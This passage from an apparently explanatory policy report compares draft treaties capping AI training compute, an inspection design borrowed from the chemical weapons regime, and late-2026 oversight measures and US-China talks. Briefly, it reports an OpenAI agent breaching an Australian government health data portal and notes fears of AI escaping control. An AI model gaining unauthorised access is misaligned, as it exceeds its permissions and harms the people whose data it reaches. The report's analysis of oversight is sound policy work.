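Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using tests to adjust the limit on computation. If a new model did as well as an older one on a broad set of tests but took half the computation to train, officials could lower the limit accordingly. This would help the limit keep up with more efficient training methods, and an imperfect test would do less damage in setting the limit than in deciding whether a government had broken the law. But this approach would not catch a small model trained only to design toxins, because such a model might do poorly on broad tests.

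### Two draft treaties

Two published drafts show what an agreement based on counting might look like. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) leaves most of the enforcement to later negotiations. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, describes an inspectorate in detail.

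| | 2023 draft | 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁴ operations for any training run, and 10²³ for further training of an existing model |
| Rules below the limit | From 10²¹ operations, developers must show that they follow safety rules | From 10²² operations, governments must report a training run before it starts, and the inspectorate can pause it |
| Chips | Governments report large concentrations | Governments put every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared facility |
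| Inspections | Parties promise to negotiate over them | Continuous checks at declared facilities, and challenge inspections elsewhere with access within 24 hours |
| Response to a violation | Parties report suspected cases to the UN Security Council | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force |
| Changing the limits | Yearly conference, and later a new agency | The inspectorate's head can act at once for 30 days, after which a council must approve the change by majority |

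Both drafts have the same main limit, but the 2025 draft applies it to training, while the 2023 draft also forbids anyone to possess or use a system above it. This wider ban would apparently outlaw the leading commercial models of 2026. A ban on possession and use would also be much harder to verify than a limit on training, because inspectors can find a data centre but could not find every stored copy of a model's weights.

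The 2025 draft would detect large projects fairly well. Sixteen H100 chips running at full speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so an undeclared cluster just below the size limit would have great difficulty breaking the main rule. But it could reach the 10²³ limit on further training in about 73 days, or about six months at a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed. The draft would miss smaller projects entirely, because someone could adapt an existing model to a harmful task with less than 10²² operations, which nobody would have to report.

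The main limit in both drafts applies whatever the purpose of the work. A laboratory that exceeded 10²⁴ operations to search for cancer drugs would break the rule, just as one designing weapons would. Under the 2025 draft, the council can make exceptions for medical technology, safety tests and similar work, but only by a two-thirds vote. Under Article I of the BWC, by contrast, work with a peaceful purpose is lawful without anyone's permission.

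Besides setting numerical limits, both drafts ban superintelligence outright, and the 2023 draft also bans human-level AI. These bans depend on what a system can do. The 2025 draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and nobody could safely test for that capability. The draft deals with this by presuming that unauthorised work above the limits aims at superintelligence, so inspectors would only have to show that someone had broken a numerical limit, without proving their purpose.

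The 2025 draft's inspection powers are stronger than anything the BWC has, but in some ways weaker than those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the draft, a majority of the council must approve a challenge inspection, whereas the OPCW's council needs a three-quarters vote to stop one. The inspected country must also approve the team, which could let it delay a visit, although the draft tries to prevent this by having the inspectorate keep lists of approved inspectors.

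The sanctions are the most troubling part of the 2025 draft. If a party has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence, it may attack the computers involved, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. The attack must be necessary and proportionate, but a government could misjudge a data centre as badly as the United States and Britain misjudged Iraq's stockpiles in 2003. No country could safely bomb a data centre in the United States or China, so the threat would deter weaker countries more than the ones most likely to build superintelligence. The 2023 draft avoids this danger but relies on a Security Council that either country can block.

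### A design borrowed from the chemical treaty

An AI agreement could combine a purpose test with counting, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. It would have three parts:

- **A general ban.** Nobody could build or keep a dangerous AI system without a peaceful justification.
- **A list of what governments must declare.** It would cover data centres above a set size, large training runs, and some specialised models, such as those trained on the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses.
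- **An inspectorate.** It would check the declarations, visit undeclared sites when a party requested it, and propose changes to the list for a majority vote.

As with the chemical schedules, the list would determine what inspectors look at, not what is legal. A small undeclared model built to design a toxin would still be banned. The BWC has a purpose test but no inspectorate, while the 2025 draft has an inspectorate organised much like the OPCW but no purpose test.

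The main objection is that the list would direct inspectors to the wrong places. Some of the chemicals on the schedules are weapons themselves, so finding one in the wrong place matters more than finding an undeclared data centre, which contains only computers. Adding specialised models to the list would help with honest laboratories, but a weapons programme would not declare its model, and a small model leaves little for satellites or electricity meters to detect.

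A second objection is that a purpose test would permit almost any general-purpose model, so the agreement would need a separate rule requiring safeguards for dangerous capabilities. Governments would then have to agree on how to test for those capabilities.

A third problem is that models can be copied. The OPCW could watch countries destroy their declared chemical weapons and record the tonnage. If a country agreed to delete a dangerous model, inspectors could watch it erase one copy but could not show that it was the only one. Inspections would be most useful before training or while the chips were running it, and much less useful once someone had copied the weights.

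Governments would also want to keep inspectors out of military data centres. The biological and chemical bans both apply to armed forces, and an AI agreement that exempted them would leave out some of the most worrying uses. Still, the hybrid could make a very large training project hard to hide, which the BWC cannot do for a large germ factory. People who think superintelligence is too dangerous for any purpose would want a fixed cap as well.

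### Why governments might refuse

An agreement is harder to enforce when governments value what it forbids. If a government would gain G by cheating and lose L if caught, and the probability of being caught is p, it expects to benefit from cheating when G is greater than p × L.

The United States expected little from germ weapons in 1969, so it had almost nothing to gain by cheating and could keep the agreement even though the chance of being caught was small. The Soviet leadership saw more value in the weapons and cheated. With AI, the gain from cheating could be very large. If a government valued a secret lead at 100 and expected to lose 150 if exposed, inspectors would need more than a two-thirds chance of catching it to deter it. These numbers are invented, but they show why an agreement on AI would need much better verification than the BWC to achieve the same compliance.

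American policy suggests that G is high. President Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the country's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. A country that believes this has little reason to accept a limit that would lock in its rival's lead.

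Governments would find it less attractive to build an advanced system in secret if they thought it might escape their own control. Recent incidents have made that fear more concrete. After the attack on Hugging Face, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Such incidents give rivals a shared interest in preventing accidents, even while they compete over capabilities. Germ weapons created a similar shared interest to some extent, since an epidemic could spread back to the attacker.

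### What exists in late 2026

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on them. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers do not cover military systems, and a company could avoid them by keeping a model off the European market. The Commission is more like a national regulator with a very large territory than an international inspectorate.

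Illinois has a law requiring audits of AI developers. A state law can bind companies that do business in the state, but it gives nobody the right to inspect a foreign government's data centre, and Congress could override it.

The US federal government relies mainly on promises from companies. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, six technology companies agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, set up internal teams to check this monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have independent board committees review the results. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord is a single page, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

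The accord has since gained some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. This is progress, but each company will hire its own auditor, whereas a chemical company does not choose its OPCW inspectors. The accord may also have more legal force than it appears to. The Federal Trade Commission is already investigating several AI companies for possible deceptive practices, and might treat a broken public promise as deception.

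In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having third-party evaluators embedded in it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see training as it happens and would be harder to deceive than evaluators who test only the finished model. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can limit what they see or ask them to leave, so the arrangement would need legal protection before a rival government could rely on it.

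#### The dialogue between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calling them an "AI Dialogue". The difference in names probably matters little, since the two statements are otherwise almost identical.

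The incident channel needs more work. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Like the BWC's confidence-building measures, the channel would let each government decide what to report, and nobody would check for omissions. One advantage over the yearly reports on laboratories is that a government whose agent has escaped may urgently want the other side to know it was an accident.

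Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). It is unclear whether the dialogue on AI has held a formal session since September.

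Both governments give up little by making the promise about military decisions, because neither wants a machine to start a war on its own. The promise would also be very hard to verify, because an outsider can count chips but cannot easily tell whether an officer considered an attack or just approved whatever the software recommended. The word "major" could also be interpreted in different ways. Meanwhile, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres.

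#### The talks on autonomous weapons

Negotiators have spent more than a decade on a narrower AI problem, weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that such weapons are defined by what they do and need not use AI. Any rule about them is therefore functional. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already restrict mines and blinding lasers.

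Its parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Government experts had already settled on elements of a possible agreement, but not on whether it should be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a few objections were enough to prevent negotiations on a treaty.

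The parties instead gave the experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" (Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

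Campaigners blame the consensus rule. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) quoted one of the organisation's officials, who accused some governments of "weaponizing" consensus to prevent progress. The BWC's parties have had the same trouble. Voting would solve only part of the problem. In October, 163 countries supported a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument, and a majority that large could write a treaty in another forum. But it could not make the United States or Russia join, and without them the treaty would leave two of the main military powers free to build autonomous weapons.
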